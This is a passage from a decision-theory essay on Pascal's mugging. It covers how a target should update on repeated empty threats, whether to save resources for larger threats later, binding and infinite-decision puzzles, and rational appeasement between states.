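How much more likely another threat becomes depends on what the target believed beforehand. Suppose its prior belief is as strong as if it had watched for ten years and received one threat. It then receives three in a single year. Adding the real threats and the real year to the imaginary ones gives four threats in eleven years, so its estimate rises from 0.1 a year to 4/11, or about 0.36. This calculation assumes that threats arrive at random at a steady but unknown rate, and it represents the prior belief by a gamma distribution. Engineers use the same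 method to estimate how often equipment breaks down, and the *Handbook of Bayesian reliability estimation methods* illustrates it with failures of nuclear reactor components.

The commenter was right about the direction. A single threat on the first day doubles the estimate from one in ten years to two in ten, and ten years without another threat bring it back to one in ten. But a target with more experience changes its estimate less after the same events. If its prior is equivalent to having seen ten threats in a hundred years, its initial estimate is still 0.1 a year, but three threats in one year raise it only to 13/101, or about 0.13.

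Three threats from the same man should not count as three independent pieces of evidence about how many muggers there are. Bostrom's mugger makes Pascal several offers in one conversation, which shows Pascal that this mugger is persistent but tells him very little about how many others exist.

A higher rate of threats usually makes each one less believable, and never more. In the formula from the 2010 forum discussion, a threat's credibility falls as P(threat), the probability that it would be made at all, rises. If threats turn out to be 3.6 times as common as the target supposed, and the target has no reason to think that people with real powers make them any more often, then each threat is 3.6 times weaker as evidence of power. The hundredth stranger who claims to run the universe should hardly worry the target, even if the first might have been slightly unsettling.

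Another commenter in *Alternate approaches* asked whether the probability changes significantly when someone makes "a bunch of cheap and familiar statements". One reply was that it doesn't have to, because even a change of one in a googolplex would be decisive when 3^^^3 units of value are at stake. The commenter answered that so small a change is decisive only if the target's reasons for and against paying were already balanced to within one part in a googolplex. A target that the hundredth mugger can still sway therefore had a problem before he spoke, since countless other remote possibilities would be influencing its decisions just as strongly.

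### How many threats are genuine

The standard way to learn from a run of identical results is Pierre-Simon Laplace's eighteenth-century rule of succession. Zabell (1989) states it for a series of independent trials, each of which succeeds or fails. If every possible rate of success is equally likely beforehand, then after *r* successes in *m* trials the probability that the next trial succeeds is (*r* + 1)/(*m* + 2). If a genuine threat counts as a success, then after *n* empty threats and no genuine ones, the next is genuine with probability 1/(*n* + 2). That is one in ten after eight empty threats and one in a hundred after 98.

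The rule gives far too high a probability at the start, since a target with no experience would give the first stranger an even chance of being genuine. It also implies that anyone who plans to go on refusing should expect to meet a genuine threat eventually, however many empty ones they have seen. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) explains that the probability that the next *z* cases will all match the first *n* is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *z* + 1), which falls toward zero as *z* grows. The paper quotes the nineteenth-century mathematician Augustus De Morgan, who calculated that if 100 cases have all gone one way and 1,000 remain, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against all the rest going the same way.

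In 1932 the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane proposed to remedy this by setting aside some prior probability for the hypothesis that there are no exceptions. For example, we can give a probability of one half to "all threats of this kind are empty" and apply Laplace's rule to the other half. A run of *n* empty threats is certain if the hypothesis is true and has probability 1/(*n* + 1) if it is false, so the run raises the probability of the hypothesis to (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The hypothesis is therefore false with probability 1/(*n* + 2), and if it is false, the next threat is genuine with probability 1/(*n* + 2). Multiplying these gives a probability of 1/(*n* + 2)^2 that the next threat is genuine, or one in 10,000 after 98 empty threats. After ten empty threats, Laplace's rule gives only an even chance that the next eleven will all be empty, while Haldane's gives 23 chances in 24.

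This greater confidence is also more fragile. After 100 empty threats, a target using Haldane's rule gives the next one a 1 in 10,404 chance of being genuine. If that threat is carried out, the hypothesis is refuted, and the target uses Laplace's rule with one success in 101 trials. Its credence that the next threat is genuine rises about two-hundredfold, to 2/103. A target that had used Laplace's rule all along would also reach 2/103, but its credence would only have about doubled.

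Neither rule keeps up with threats that grow tenfold each time. If the first threat is of a harm of 1, the expected harm of the next threat is:

| Empty threats so far | Next threat | Laplace's rule | Haldane's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 100 | 25 | 6.25 |
| 5 | 100,000 | about 14,000 | about 2,000 |
| 10 | 10^10 | about 830 million | about 69 million |

The target learns less from each empty threat than from the one before. The hundredth lowers its credence by about one per cent under Laplace's rule and two per cent under Haldane's. Threats that keep growing by a fixed percentage will therefore eventually grow faster than the credence falls, though this may take a while if the percentage is small. Threats that grow by a fixed amount are easier to handle. If they start at 10 and rise by 10 each time, the expected harm never reaches 10 under Laplace's rule. Under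 Haldane's, it shrinks towards zero and drops below a cost of 1 at the eighth threat.

Both rules start from a credence much higher than anyone would give to a claim of magical powers. When credence starts low, the effect of empty threats depends on why it is low. Imagine two targets that both give the first threat one chance in a million of being genuine. One is sure that roughly one such threat in a million is genuine. In the notation of Wagenmakers and colleagues, its prior gives a credence of 1/(*n* + 1,000,000) after *n* empty threats, so a hundred of them barely change its credence, and halving it would take a million. The other target is nearly certain that no such threat is ever genuine, but gives two chances in a million to the possibility that some are, at a rate it knows nothing about. After the same hundred empty threats, its credence is about one in five billion.

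Most people's doubts about the mugger are probably closer to the second kind. They think that nobody has such powers, and a run of empty threats helps to confirm it. Even so, their credence in the threat falls only roughly as the inverse square of the number of refusals, so a threat that grows tenfold each time will still outpace that decline.

### What the target has to be able to see

A target learns whether threats are empty only by refusing them. If it pays, it sees no harm whether or not the threat was empty, so it cannot add the encounter to its count. In the example with threats of 10, 20 and 30, a target that uses Haldane's prior and follows the one-shot rule pays at the first threat, for which the expected harm is 2.5. Because it does not learn whether that threat was empty, it may keep paying in response to threats it would have learned to ignore by refusing seven times.

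Unlike a threat, an offer can be tested only by accepting it. If Pascal turns the mugger down, even a hundred times, he doesn't learn whether the mugger would have kept his promise. The cheapest test would have been to hand over a coin at the beginning and see whether two came back the next day. But that would mostly have taught him about small promises, because a swindler can afford to keep those in order to be believed about a larger one.

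Many threats can't be tested at all. Yudkowsky's stranger threatened people in a simulation. The opening post of *Alternate approaches* points out that these people could never interact with the target's part of the world, and asks why they should matter. Their isolation may be a poor reason for indifference, but if the target can never detect the deaths, the morning after a refusal will look the same whether or not they happened. Refusing a thousand such threats would therefore give the target no evidence that they were empty.

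If you refuse a threat and see no harm, how much you learn depends on how likely you were to notice the harm. If you would notice the harm from a genuine threat with probability *d*, then seeing none multiplies the odds that the threat was genuine by 1 − *d*. When *d* is 90 per cent, the odds fall to a tenth of what they were. When *d* is 1 per cent, perhaps because the threatener has set the date a century ahead, the odds fall by only 1 per cent.

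The earlier threats also have to resemble the next one. Wagenmakers and colleagues connect these rules to exchangeability, the assumption that the results would be just as probable in any other order. That assumption is reasonable for draws from an urn but doubtful for threats that keep growing, because the next threat is always larger than every tested one. A man who has threatened a hundred times to break a window and failed each time probably can't blow up the sun. But if a hundred different people made that threat and failed, the target learns rather little about someone else who has never threatened a window.

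The puppethood commenter expected to give in if a mugger appeared out of thin air, unlike all previous muggers, because his reasoning from repeated muggings would not apply. This seems right to me as a judgment about evidence, but only if the strange arrival is hard to fake. A mugger can easily differ from the previous ones by wearing a new costume or telling a new story.

### One threatener who keeps raising the figure

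When the same person returns with a larger threat, the target learns something about whether he is bluffing. After a refusal, someone who can carry out his threat may do so instead of talking further, while a bluffer can only keep talking or leave. Suppose an honest threatener, meaning one who can and eventually will carry out the threat, responds to a refusal with a larger threat 30% of the time, and a bluffer does so 90% of the time. Then each larger threat cuts the odds that he is honest to a third of what they were.

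Call this factor *L*, and let *g* be the factor by which each raise multiplies the threatened harm. When the odds are tiny, they almost equal the probability, so each raise multiplies the expected harm by about *g* × *L*. A raise therefore strengthens the threatener's case if this product is above 1 and weakens it if the product is below 1.

With *L* = 1/3, doubling the threat multiplies expected harm by 2/3, so a threatener who keeps doubling becomes steadily easier to refuse. Tripling leaves expected harm unchanged, and a tenfold raise multiplies it by 10/3. If a threatener's odds of honesty start at one in a billion, and he threatens a harm of 10 and demands something worth 1 to the target, expected harm starts at 10^-8. It reaches about 0.7 after 15 tenfold raises and about 2.3 after the sixteenth. Under the one-shot rule the target should then give in, even though the odds that the threatener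 is honest have fallen to about 2 in 10^17.

The threatener chooses *g*, so a fixed *L* offers little protection. If doubling the threat doesn't work, he can quadruple it. The target is safe from raises of every size only if *L* is at most 1/*g* each time. A thousandfold raise, for example, would have to be at least a thousand times likelier from a bluffer than from an honest threatener. There is some reason to expect this, since a bluffer can name any number and an honest threatener is limited by what he can do. But how quickly the power to carry out threats becomes rarer as they grow is the question of how credence depends on size, and the raise itself doesn't answer it.

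We might also expect *L* to drift towards 1, because honest threateners presumably differ in patience. Suppose that bluffers always raise the figure, that most honest threateners do so one time in three, and that one honest threatener in a thousand would keep raising it forever to see what the target will do. Most of the impatient ones stop raising early. After about seven raises, most of the remaining honest threateners are patient ones, who behave exactly as bluffers do, so further raises give the target almost no information. However many raises there are, the odds of honesty can't fall below a thousandth of their starting value.

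On those figures, doubling eventually works. Expected harm falls for the first few raises, then climbs, and exceeds the cost of paying at the thirty-seventh. A target that correctly calculated *L* = 1/3 from the first refusal would therefore be wrong to conclude that it could safely ignore anyone who merely doubled.

### Demonstrations

A threatener can offer proof that he can carry out his threat instead of making the threat bigger. In the 2010 discussion, one participant told another to give $100 to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, or he would blow up the sun. The other refused. He said that, by the economists' account of preference, his refusal showed that the chance of the sun being blown up, times the sun's value, was worth less to him than $100. Asked whether it would change his mind "if I blew up the moon as a warning shot", he said yes.

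Like a raise, a demonstration multiplies the odds that the threatener has the power he claims, by the probability of the display if he has it divided by its probability if he does not. If a display is a million times likelier from someone with real power than from a bluffer, the target can reasonably raise its credence from one in a billion to about one in a thousand. For a demand that would lose the target 1 unit, the tipping point then falls from a billion units to about a thousand.

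*Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky): Pascal’s Muggle Infinitesimal Priors and Strong Evidence* takes up Yudkowsky's mugger who tears open the sky, and recommends paying him only after the display. A man who only talks can profit from lying. Once he has opened the sky, he has used resources worth more than the five dollars he is asking for, and with such abilities he could get money more easily in other ways, so a swindle no longer explains what he is doing. A commenter on the essay added that a poorly dressed stranger with an outlandish story and a request for money is not unusual, so the story alone leaves a swindle by far the most likely explanation.

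*Pascal's Muggle* still concludes that the witness is probably dreaming, hypnotized or mad. That possibility limits how much a demonstration can prove. If the target has a one-in-a-billion chance of hallucinating such a scene, then seeing it is at most a billion times more likely if the mugger has real powers than if he doesn't. The essay argues that the chance of neurons rearranging themselves to fake the experience is always greater than one in a googolplex. Repeating the display helps only if the errors are independent, and someone who is dreaming the first hole in the sky may well dream the second.

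The strength of a display as evidence depends on how hard it is to fake, and it can be much easier to fake than it looks. A demonstration is also strongest as evidence of powers no greater than the ones it shows. Destroying the moon shows that someone can destroy moons. It is weaker evidence that they can destroy the sun, which has about 27 million times the moon's mass, and it is not direct evidence that anyone can simulate 3^^^^3 people. It is also better evidence of ability than of intention, since someone who has just blown up the moon to make a point may not spare those who give in.

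The lack of a demonstration is also evidence. The participant in the 2010 discussion who wanted the target to investigate pointed out that a blackmailer with a real threat has an interest in helping the target check it. If someone with the power would agree to a harmless test nine times in ten, and a bluffer never could, then a refusal cuts the odds that the threatener is honest to a tenth of what they were. Like repeated raises, hearing the same excuse again adds little evidence, because most of those who had the power but refused to show it the first time will refuse the second time too.

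His opponent said that investigation could change the probability but not the structure of the problem. He wanted to know whether a blackmailer with limited resources could create an arbitrarily large expected harm. Unless the target assigns a separate and much lower probability to larger claims, this is hard to rule out, because the blackmailer can give one demonstration and then threaten greater harm.

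When one person proves they can carry out a threat, other people's threats can become more believable, even if they have proved nothing. The participant who had asked about the moon argued that if one person's chance of being able to destroy the sun is large enough to matter, another person's very likely is too.

How much one proven threat should raise the target's belief in the next depends on what the target doubted. Suppose the probability that sun-destroying powers exist is one in a billion, and that if they do exist, one in a thousand of the people who claim them has them. The target should then give any such claim a probability of one in 10^12. If one man's demonstration makes it almost certain that the powers exist, the probability that the next stranger who claims them has them rises to about one in a thousand, a billion times higher than before, even though he has offered no proof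 of his own. A robber who shows his gun proves only that he has one, because everybody already knew that guns exist, so the target learns very little about whether the next man who claims to have a gun is telling the truth.

An empty threat is weaker evidence about other threateners than a demonstrated one. Exposing one fraud shows that he lacks the power to carry out his threat, but someone else might have it. A long record of empty threats therefore lowers your credence in the next threat gradually, and a single convincing demonstration can quickly raise it again.

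### When the record is enough

A record of empty threats is most useful to a target whose threateners have limited means. Suppose no threat can exceed a harm of one million, and paying costs 1. Under Laplace's rule, the target needs nearly a million empty threats before it can refuse the largest on the evidence alone. Under Haldane's, it needs 998. If it began 99.9 per cent sure that every threat of this kind is empty, it needs 31. These figures assume that the target can see what follows a refusal, that small threats are good evidence about large ones, and that it can withstand the harm from refusing while it is still learning.

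The third assumption is the easiest to meet in a rising sequence, because the early threats are small and a mistake about them does the least harm. The second is the weakest, because the target has only small threats to learn from. If the largest threats come from people of a different kind, the 31 refusals may be almost no evidence about them.

If threats can grow without limit, evidence can justify refusing them as long as it lowers the target's credence in them at least as fast as they grow. Counting earlier threats that proved empty lowers credence fast enough when threats rise by a fixed amount, at least under Haldane's rule, but not when they rise by a fixed percentage. A single threatener's behaviour can also lower it fast enough for a while, until the only honest threateners the target hasn't ruled out are those who would have behaved like bluffers anyway. If the harm would be invisible,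 the target learns nothing from refusing, so it must decide about the thousandth threat with the same credence it had in the first.

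## Whether to keep your resources for a larger threat later

A target that cannot dismiss a threat might still refuse to pay in order to save the money for a worse one. Someone who gives his wallet to one mugger has nothing left to offer a later one, who may threaten more people or bring better proof. The target still multiplies harm by probability, but also counts the harm that the same money could prevent later.

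### What the money could still do

In the 2010 forum discussion, the participant who wanted the target to investigate argued that it should keep its money in case a larger threat came later. His opponent replied that the usual calculation already allows for other muggers, because it includes the value of the future in which nothing comes of the present threat. The first participant objected that there are two such futures, one in which the target has kept its money and one in which it has spent it. He said the future in which it kept the money is worth more if that money might one day save the sun.

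He wrote out the comparison for a threat to blow up the sun. His formulas treat a target that pays now as unable to pay again. They use these quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the present threat is real.
- *f* is the probability that a real threat to the sun will come later.
- *r* is the probability that the target will recognize a later real threat as real.
- *S* is the value of a future in which the sun survives, and *D* is the value of one in which it does not.

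The value of paying now is:

(1 − *f*) × *S* + *f* × *D*

The value of refusing now is:

(1 − *p*) × (1 − *f* + *f* × *r*) × *S* + (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × (1 − *r*)) × *D*

Suppose the present threat is real with probability *p*, a real threat comes later with probability *f*, and the target would recognize that later threat with probability *r*. A target that gives in now loses the sun if a real threat comes later. A target that refuses loses it if the present threat is real, or if the present threat is false and the target fails to recognize a later real one. Refusing has the lower chance of losing the sun when *p* is less than *f* × *r* / (1 − *f* × (1 − *r*)). If a later real threat is unlikely, this threshold is close to *f* × *r*, the chance that a real threat will come later and the target will recognize it.

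Suppose the present threat has a one in a million chance of being real, and there is a 1 per cent chance that a real threat will come later. A target that would recognize the later threat half the time should refuse now, because refusing cuts its chance of losing the sun from 1 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. But if it would recognize a real threat only once in 100,000 times, it should give in now, because *f* × *r* is one in 10 million, which is smaller than the chance that the present threat is real.

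The formulas leave out the false threats that arrive before the real one, although the participant's argument began with them. Suppose there are a thousand of these, and each has a 1 per cent chance of fooling the target into paying. The target then has about one chance in 23,000 of still having the money when the real threat arrives. Saving helps if the target can tell real threats from false ones, or expects later threats to be larger. Otherwise, it gains nothing by keeping its money for another threat just like this one.

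The participant also claimed that a mugger has to persuade the target that no other muggers of similar credibility exist. He said real muggers do this by showing a weapon, which makes them far more believable than someone who only talks about the sun. This overstates the protection, because the mugger only has to make the expected harm of his threat larger than the harm the target hopes to prevent by saving its money, which he can try to do by naming a bigger number.

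### A target that can pay once

Suppose the target can afford only one payment and the money has little other value. It should keep the money if the chance of a later threat, multiplied by that threat's expected harm, exceeds the expected harm of the present threat.

Suppose the present threat has an expected harm of 100, and a later threat would be ten times larger and equally believable, so its expected harm would be 1,000. The break-even chance of the later threat arriving is then 10 per cent. If the chance is 50 per cent, keeping the money averts an expected harm of 500, and the target should refuse now. If it is 5 per cent, keeping the money averts only 50, and the target should pay. Estimating the chance from past threats is a separate problem, and a target with little experience could easily be wrong by more than the difference between 5 and 50 per cent.

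If larger threats are less believable, the target needs a better chance of meeting one to justify saving its resources. When credence is inversely proportional to the square root of the harm, a tenfold larger threat has only about 3.2 times the expected harm, and the break-even chance rises to about 32 per cent. When credence is inversely proportional to the harm itself, as under Hanson's leverage penalty, a larger threat has no more expected harm than a smaller one, so there is no reason to wait for it.

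Better proof can justify waiting even when the later threat is no larger. Suppose, as before, that a demonstration would raise the target's credence from one in a billion to one in a thousand, and that today's mugger offers only his word. If both threaten the same harm, the target should keep its money if it has more than one chance in a million of meeting someone who can give the demonstration. I think this is the strongest form of the participant's advice because the target knows what it is waiting for.

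Saving money for a larger threat later still does not justify refusing a threat of every size. Let *V* be the harm the target could expect to prevent later by keeping the money. The tipping point rises from *c*/*p* to *V*/*p*, but today's mugger can still name a harm above it. If hearing that figure makes the target expect larger threats from other people, *V* rises too, and the target may keep refusing. To do so as the threats grow, the target must keep expecting future threats to exceed the present one, which creates other problems.

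### A target that can pay many times

Saving for a later threat matters less to a target with more money. If the target can afford ten payments and expects at most one more threat, paying now costs it only the money, because it will still have enough to pay again.

A target with enough money to pay the first ten threats might still run out if the series is long. Suppose each threat is followed by another half the time, so the chance of an eleventh is one in 1,024. If each threat is one and a half times larger than the last, the expected value of the payment the target would miss is about 6 per cent of the first payment, so it should pay the first threat and risk running out. If each is ten times larger, the eleventh is 10 billion times the first, and the expected value of the missed payment is nearly 10 million times the first payment. Having more money therefore weakens the case for saving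 only if the probability of further threats falls faster than their size grows.

If the demands grow as well, early payments rarely decide whether the target can afford a later one. Suppose the demands are 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. The first three total 111. A target with 900 cannot pay the fourth even if it refuses the others, and a target with 1,200 can pay all four. Only a target with between 1,000 and 1,111 has to refuse an earlier demand to pay the last.

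Some resources cannot be split up in this way. If the mugger demands control over the target's own decisions, as the puppethood commenter feared, even a rich target can give in only once, like someone with a single wallet, because it would then have no power to meet a later mugger's demands.

### Why saving cannot justify never paying

Return to a target that can pay only once. Each threat is ten times larger than the last and equally believable, and each is followed by another half the time. Call the first threat stage 0 and let its expected harm be 1. The target chooses a stage at which to pay:

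| Plan | Chance of reaching that stage | Expected harm of the threat there | Expected harm averted, judged from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay at stage 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pay at stage 1 | 1/2 | 10 | 5 |
| Pay at stage 2 | 1/4 | 100 | 25 |
| Pay at stage 10 | 1/1,024 | 10^10 | about 9.8 million |
| Pay at stage 30 | about one in a billion | 10^30 | about 9 × 10^20 |
| Never pay | – | – | 0 |

Planning to pay at stage *n* averts 5^*n* times the expected harm of the first threat, so at every stage, planning to pay at the next one averts five times as much as paying now. A target that always acts on this comparison never pays, and so averts no harm.

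The total expected harm is infinite under every plan, because the target can pay at only one stage and the expected harm at the other stages keeps growing. The table therefore compares how much harm each plan averts, not how much remains.

In practice, the later plans closely resemble flat refusal. A target that plans to pay at stage 30 has only about one chance in a billion of ever paying. But unlike flat refusal, the plan can be exploited if the target decides by the size of the threat and not the number of earlier ones, because a mugger can skip the first 30 stages and make the large threat immediately.

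The difficulty disappears if threats have a maximum size. If no threatener can do more than a million times the harm of the first threat, the best plan is to pay at stage 6, which averts 15,625 times the expected harm of the first threat. Waiting longer halves the chance of another threat without making it any larger. This plan means refusing small threats and paying large ones, so under the saving argument one would pay exactly the threats that a defender of flat refusal most wants to resist.

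The philosopher John Pollock described a simpler case of the same kind in 1983, quoted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013). Ordinary fine wine eventually goes bad, but EverBetter Wine improves forever. Whatever day its owner chooses to drink it, a later one would be better, but if he always waits, he never tastes it. Unlike the target, he runs no risk by waiting, since the bottle will still be there tomorrow.

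A risk of loss can be enough to make waiting forever a mistake. In the forum post *An optimal stopping paradox*, a company's value grows steadily while it faces a constant risk of ruin. The owner should eventually sell, because he has more to lose as the company grows. The post argues that if he waits once he will wait forever and receive nothing, but this assumes that he has the same problem at every moment. Suppose the company's value rises by 1 a day and it has a 1 per cent chance of ruin each day. After ten days, waiting another day adds 1 and risks an expected loss of 0.1. After 100 days the expected loss equals the gain, and he should sell. The target never reaches such a point, because its threats grow by a constant factor and it always stands to gain five times as much by waiting as it stands to lose.

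### Infinite decisions and binding

In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2004), Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne discuss puzzles in which a series of individually sensible choices leads to disaster. In one, God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. The man accepts, since Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant. At the end of each day in Hell, God offers him two more days in Heaven for another day in Hell. He accepts every time, so he spends eternity in Hell and never gets his days in Heaven.

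Arntzenius and colleagues say his mistake is to judge each offer without considering which later offers he will accept. The target makes the same mistake if it values its money for what the money could do at the next stage, without considering whether it would spend the money then.

A harder puzzle, "Satan's Apple", rules out this mistake. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may take as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, God expels her from the Garden. She wants most of all to stay, and after that to eat as much apple as she can. Satan points out that she is better off taking the first piece, whatever she does about the others. If she takes finitely many others, one more does no harm. If she takes infinitely many, she will lose the Garden anyway and might as well have the extra piece. The same reasoning applies to every piece, so she takes them all and God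 expels her.

Arntzenius and colleagues reject Satan's argument for the case where Eve chooses all her pieces at once. If she has finitely many choices, there is a best overall selection, and it must include every piece that is better to take whatever else she does. If she has infinitely many, there may be no best selection, and she has no obligation to take every such piece. Taking a million pieces is better than taking none, and taking a million and one is better still, so she can only rank the options. The target can likewise rank paying at stage 10 above paying at stage 9, and both above never paying, but it cannot identify a best stage at which to pay.

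If Eve decides about one piece at a time, what she should do depends on whether she can bind herself, meaning make her later choices now and be unable to revise them. If she can, she may commit to taking the first million pieces and no more. If she can't, and she is sure that taking this piece won't affect her later choices, Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that she is rationally required to take every piece and lose the Garden. They compare her to an endless row of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece. Adviser 37 cannot affect the others, so he can only help her by recommending piece 37. In their view, Eve loses the Garden because she cannot bind herself, not because she is irrational.

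A target that cannot bind itself, and that does the best thing at every stage, cannot correctly predict what it will do. Eve does better to take each piece whatever she does later, but the target's best choice depends on what it will do later. It should wait if it expects to pay at a later stage, but if it expects never to pay, keeping the money is useless and it should pay now. Suppose stage 10 is the last at which it would pay. At stage 11 it would then expect no later payment, so it should pay after all. If there is no last such stage, then at each stage where it would pay, it has a reason to wait for the next.

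Binding would solve this problem if it held, though the target would still have to choose a stage arbitrarily. Arntzenius and colleagues note that if Eve had even a one-in-10-million chance of lapsing at each piece, independently of the others, she would almost certainly take infinitely many. The target has an easier task than Eve, because a commitment to pay at stage 10 only has to last for ten stages.

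Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects the claim that a decision rule is blameless if it leads to disaster only for agents who cannot bind themselves to later choices. He argues that this claim has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* describes sequences in which each choice is better than the last, but the limit is far worse than the sequence would suggest. People in this situation are open to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves them worse off although they wanted each one, even when their preferences have no obvious defect. The paper considers binding as one of several remedies. If Meacham is right, a target that waits forever and never pays cannot excuse its decision rule by saying that the rule would have worked if the target had been able to bind itself.

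One could also give up the search for a best plan. In *Plans And Decisions*, Pollock (2005) argued that finding an optimal plan is not the aim of rational choice, however "optimal" is defined, and described decision-making as a continuing process without a precise goal. That is sensible for most decisions, but a target facing these threats would need some limit on how often it improves its plan, since it can always do so by waiting once more. A forum commenter on a similar puzzle, in which the contents of a box double each day it stays shut, thought that a finite mind has such a limit. If it ever returns to an earlier state, it knows that it would go on waiting forever, so it should open the box. Its longest possible wait then depends on its memory, not on the value of the box's contents.

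### Unseen rewards for refusing

In Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, the possibility of other muggers also gives Pascal a reason to refuse, but he doesn't need to save any money for them. When the mugger has nearly won, a stranger asks how anyone knows that the mugger's colleagues are on his side. One of them might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for declining the offer. The mugger calls this outlandish, but he cannot give it a probability of zero after insisting that Pascal should not give the mugger's own story a probability of zero. Hiller and Hasan call this the "many muggers" reply, after the objection to Pascal's wager that many possible gods might reward different beliefs.

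Pascal first suggests that all such bizarre stories share the same minimal probability. The mugger answers that a story with several independent parts must be less likely than any one of them, and the stranger agrees. He then proposes the weaker claim that every remote outcome of paying is cancelled by an equally valuable and equally probable outcome of refusing. For example, the wallet might grow wings and land in the mugger's sink if he took it home, but it might just as well fly into Pascal's sink if Pascal kept it. That leaves Pascal comparing ten livres with nothing, so he keeps his wallet.

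According to Hiller and Hasan, the offer worked because people noticed the remote rewards for paying but not those for refusing. They do not recommend ignoring small probabilities in general. An unnecessary drive slightly raises the risk of climate damage, and standing close to a mugger raises the risk of being hit on the head. These risks still count because skipping the drive or stepping back carries no matching risk.

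Unlike the argument for saving resources, this reply could support refusing every threat, however large. If every possible reward for paying is matched by an equal and equally likely reward for refusing, a larger promise gives no more reason to pay. The same would hold for threats if someone unseen were equally likely to inflict the same harm on a target that paid.

But the two probabilities have to match exactly, or the difference between them has to shrink as fast as the promises grow. Suppose a reward of 10^40 days has one chance in 10^20 of following a refusal, and the chance of its following payment is higher by one part in a billion. The difference is one in 10^29, which gives paying an expected advantage of 10^11 days. If the sum over possible rewards diverges, as Pascal's did when the mugger's colleagues appeared, even a constant difference of one part in a billion gives paying an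 infinite expected advantage.

Before the mugger speaks, Pascal has no reason to favour paying over refusing, so the possible rewards for each could plausibly balance. Once the mugger speaks, Pascal has evidence about only one side. The mugger makes this objection himself when he asks whether giving his word should count for something. The stranger replies that asking for a wallet is itself a sign of fraud. That is a good reason to distrust the mugger, but it doesn't restore an exact balance. If the mugger's words count against his story, the unseen rewards for refusing outweigh his offer, and Pascal has a reason to refuse that grows with the size of the promise. If they count even slightly in its favour, it is his reason to pay that grows.

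Hiller and Hasan allow for this through their stranger, who says that some possibilities may objectively be more likely than others, but that Pascal has no grounds for thinking the total is greater on either side. If he did have grounds, the stranger says, perhaps he should accept. Their reply therefore works best against a mugger who only talks, because his words are weak evidence of anything. It would fail against a mugger who tore open the sky and offered a reward for payment, because Pascal would have seen no comparable sign from anyone who rewards refusal.

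### When refusing uses up the resources

The argument for saving resources assumes that refusing leaves the target able to act later, which may be false if the present threat is real. The commenter who worried about becoming a puppet saw that the argument could support either refusing or paying. Someone might later threaten him with endless harm, so he should keep his five dollars for that person. But if he refused the present mugger, the harm might leave him helpless when the endless threat arrived, so he should pay now. He concluded that this reasoning couldn't help him decide.

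In conflicts between states, resistance is often what uses up the resources. Treisman's *Rational Appeasement* (2004) models a central power facing two challengers in turn. Each challenger either gives the centre something worth *t* to it or challenges it. If challenged, the centre can concede or fight, and a fight lowers each side's payoff by *k*. A strong centre wins *t* by fighting and a weak one wins nothing, but the challengers know only the probability *s* that the centre is strong. In the standard theory, a weak centre may fight the first challenger to look strong to the second.

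Treisman also assumes that fighting exhausts the centre. Even a strong centre, which wins *t* from its first fight, wins only *t*/*w* from a second, where *w* is greater than 1. Suppose *t* is 1.5, the cost of fighting *k* is 1, *w* is 2 and *s* is three-quarters. If a strong centre fights the first challenger, it gains 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. A second fight would win it only 0.75 and cost 1, so it would not fight again. The second challenger knows this and challenges, and the centre finishes with 0.5.

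If the centre concedes to the first challenger, it keeps its full strength. The second challenger would then lose 1.5 by giving in and an average of 1.875 by challenging (a three-quarters chance of losing 2.5), so it gives in. The centre finishes with 1.5 instead of 0.5. Strong and weak centres both concede to the first challenger, so conceding does not reveal that a centre is weak.

This outcome requires *t* to be at least *k* and no more than the smaller of 2*wk* and *ks*/(1 − *s*), which are 4 and 3 here. Fighting the first challenger deters the second only if *t* is at least *wk*, which is 2, so deterrence cannot work with these figures. When the centre can choose its demands, conceding to the first challenger is more likely to be the only workable course if the second is more warlike, meaning that it loses less by fighting. This resembles the advice to save resources for a larger threat,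 but here the centre saves them by conceding to the first challenger.

Which response saves resources therefore depends on how much each one uses up. Someone being mugged loses their wallet by paying and loses nothing by refusing if the mugger is bluffing, whereas a state that refuses and has to fight loses military strength even when it wins. Treisman notes that his argument has less force when fights use few resources, because the centre can then fight many times without becoming too weak to deter anyone. It does not apply at all if victory brings in more resources than the fight consumed.

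His historical examples are Britain and Spain. Between 1895 and the early 1900s, Britain gave way to the United States over Venezuela's border, a Central American canal and Alaska's border. For part of that time, Britain had up to 300,000 troops in South Africa for the Boer War, and France and Russia were more dangerous rivals than the United States. France backed down when Britain mobilized its navy over Fashoda, in Sudan, in 1898, which suggests that France had not taken the concession over Venezuela as a sign of weakness.

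Spain under Philip IV fought to protect its reputation. Its intervention in a succession dispute in Mantua, Italy, took money from its forces in the Netherlands, whose funding fell from 39 million florins in 1621–25 to 29 million in 1626–30. The Dutch responded with more attacks and captured the Spanish treasure fleet in 1628. By 1640, Spain could not deter revolt even in Catalonia. Treisman uses these cases to illustrate his model, not to test it, and many other factors shaped what both empires did and what became of them.

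## How paying or refusing changes the number of threats you receive

So far we have assumed that threateners know nothing about how the target behaves. But people who make threats for gain prefer targets who pay, so each response can change how many threats the target receives later. This gives the target a reason to refuse even when it can't dismiss the current threat.

### The incentive argument

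One forum commenter thought the biggest complication in Pascal's mugging was that your policy affects how many threats you receive. If you are known to pay, the people who approach you claiming magical powers will far outnumber the beings who have them, because your payments attract the claims. If you are known to refuse, liars have no reason to approach you, and neither does anyone with real powers who would use them only to get paid.

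The argument works only against threateners who hope to gain something. To isolate the arithmetic, the same commenter imagined a mugger whose request costs the target nothing and brings the mugger no benefit. Another commenter left out the mugger altogether. Suppose it merely occurs to you that a vast number of creatures will be tortured unless you throw a quarter out of the nearest window. Nobody invented this danger to get your quarter, so a reputation for keeping quarters won't make it any rarer. (It might equally occur to you that they will be tortured if you do throw it.)

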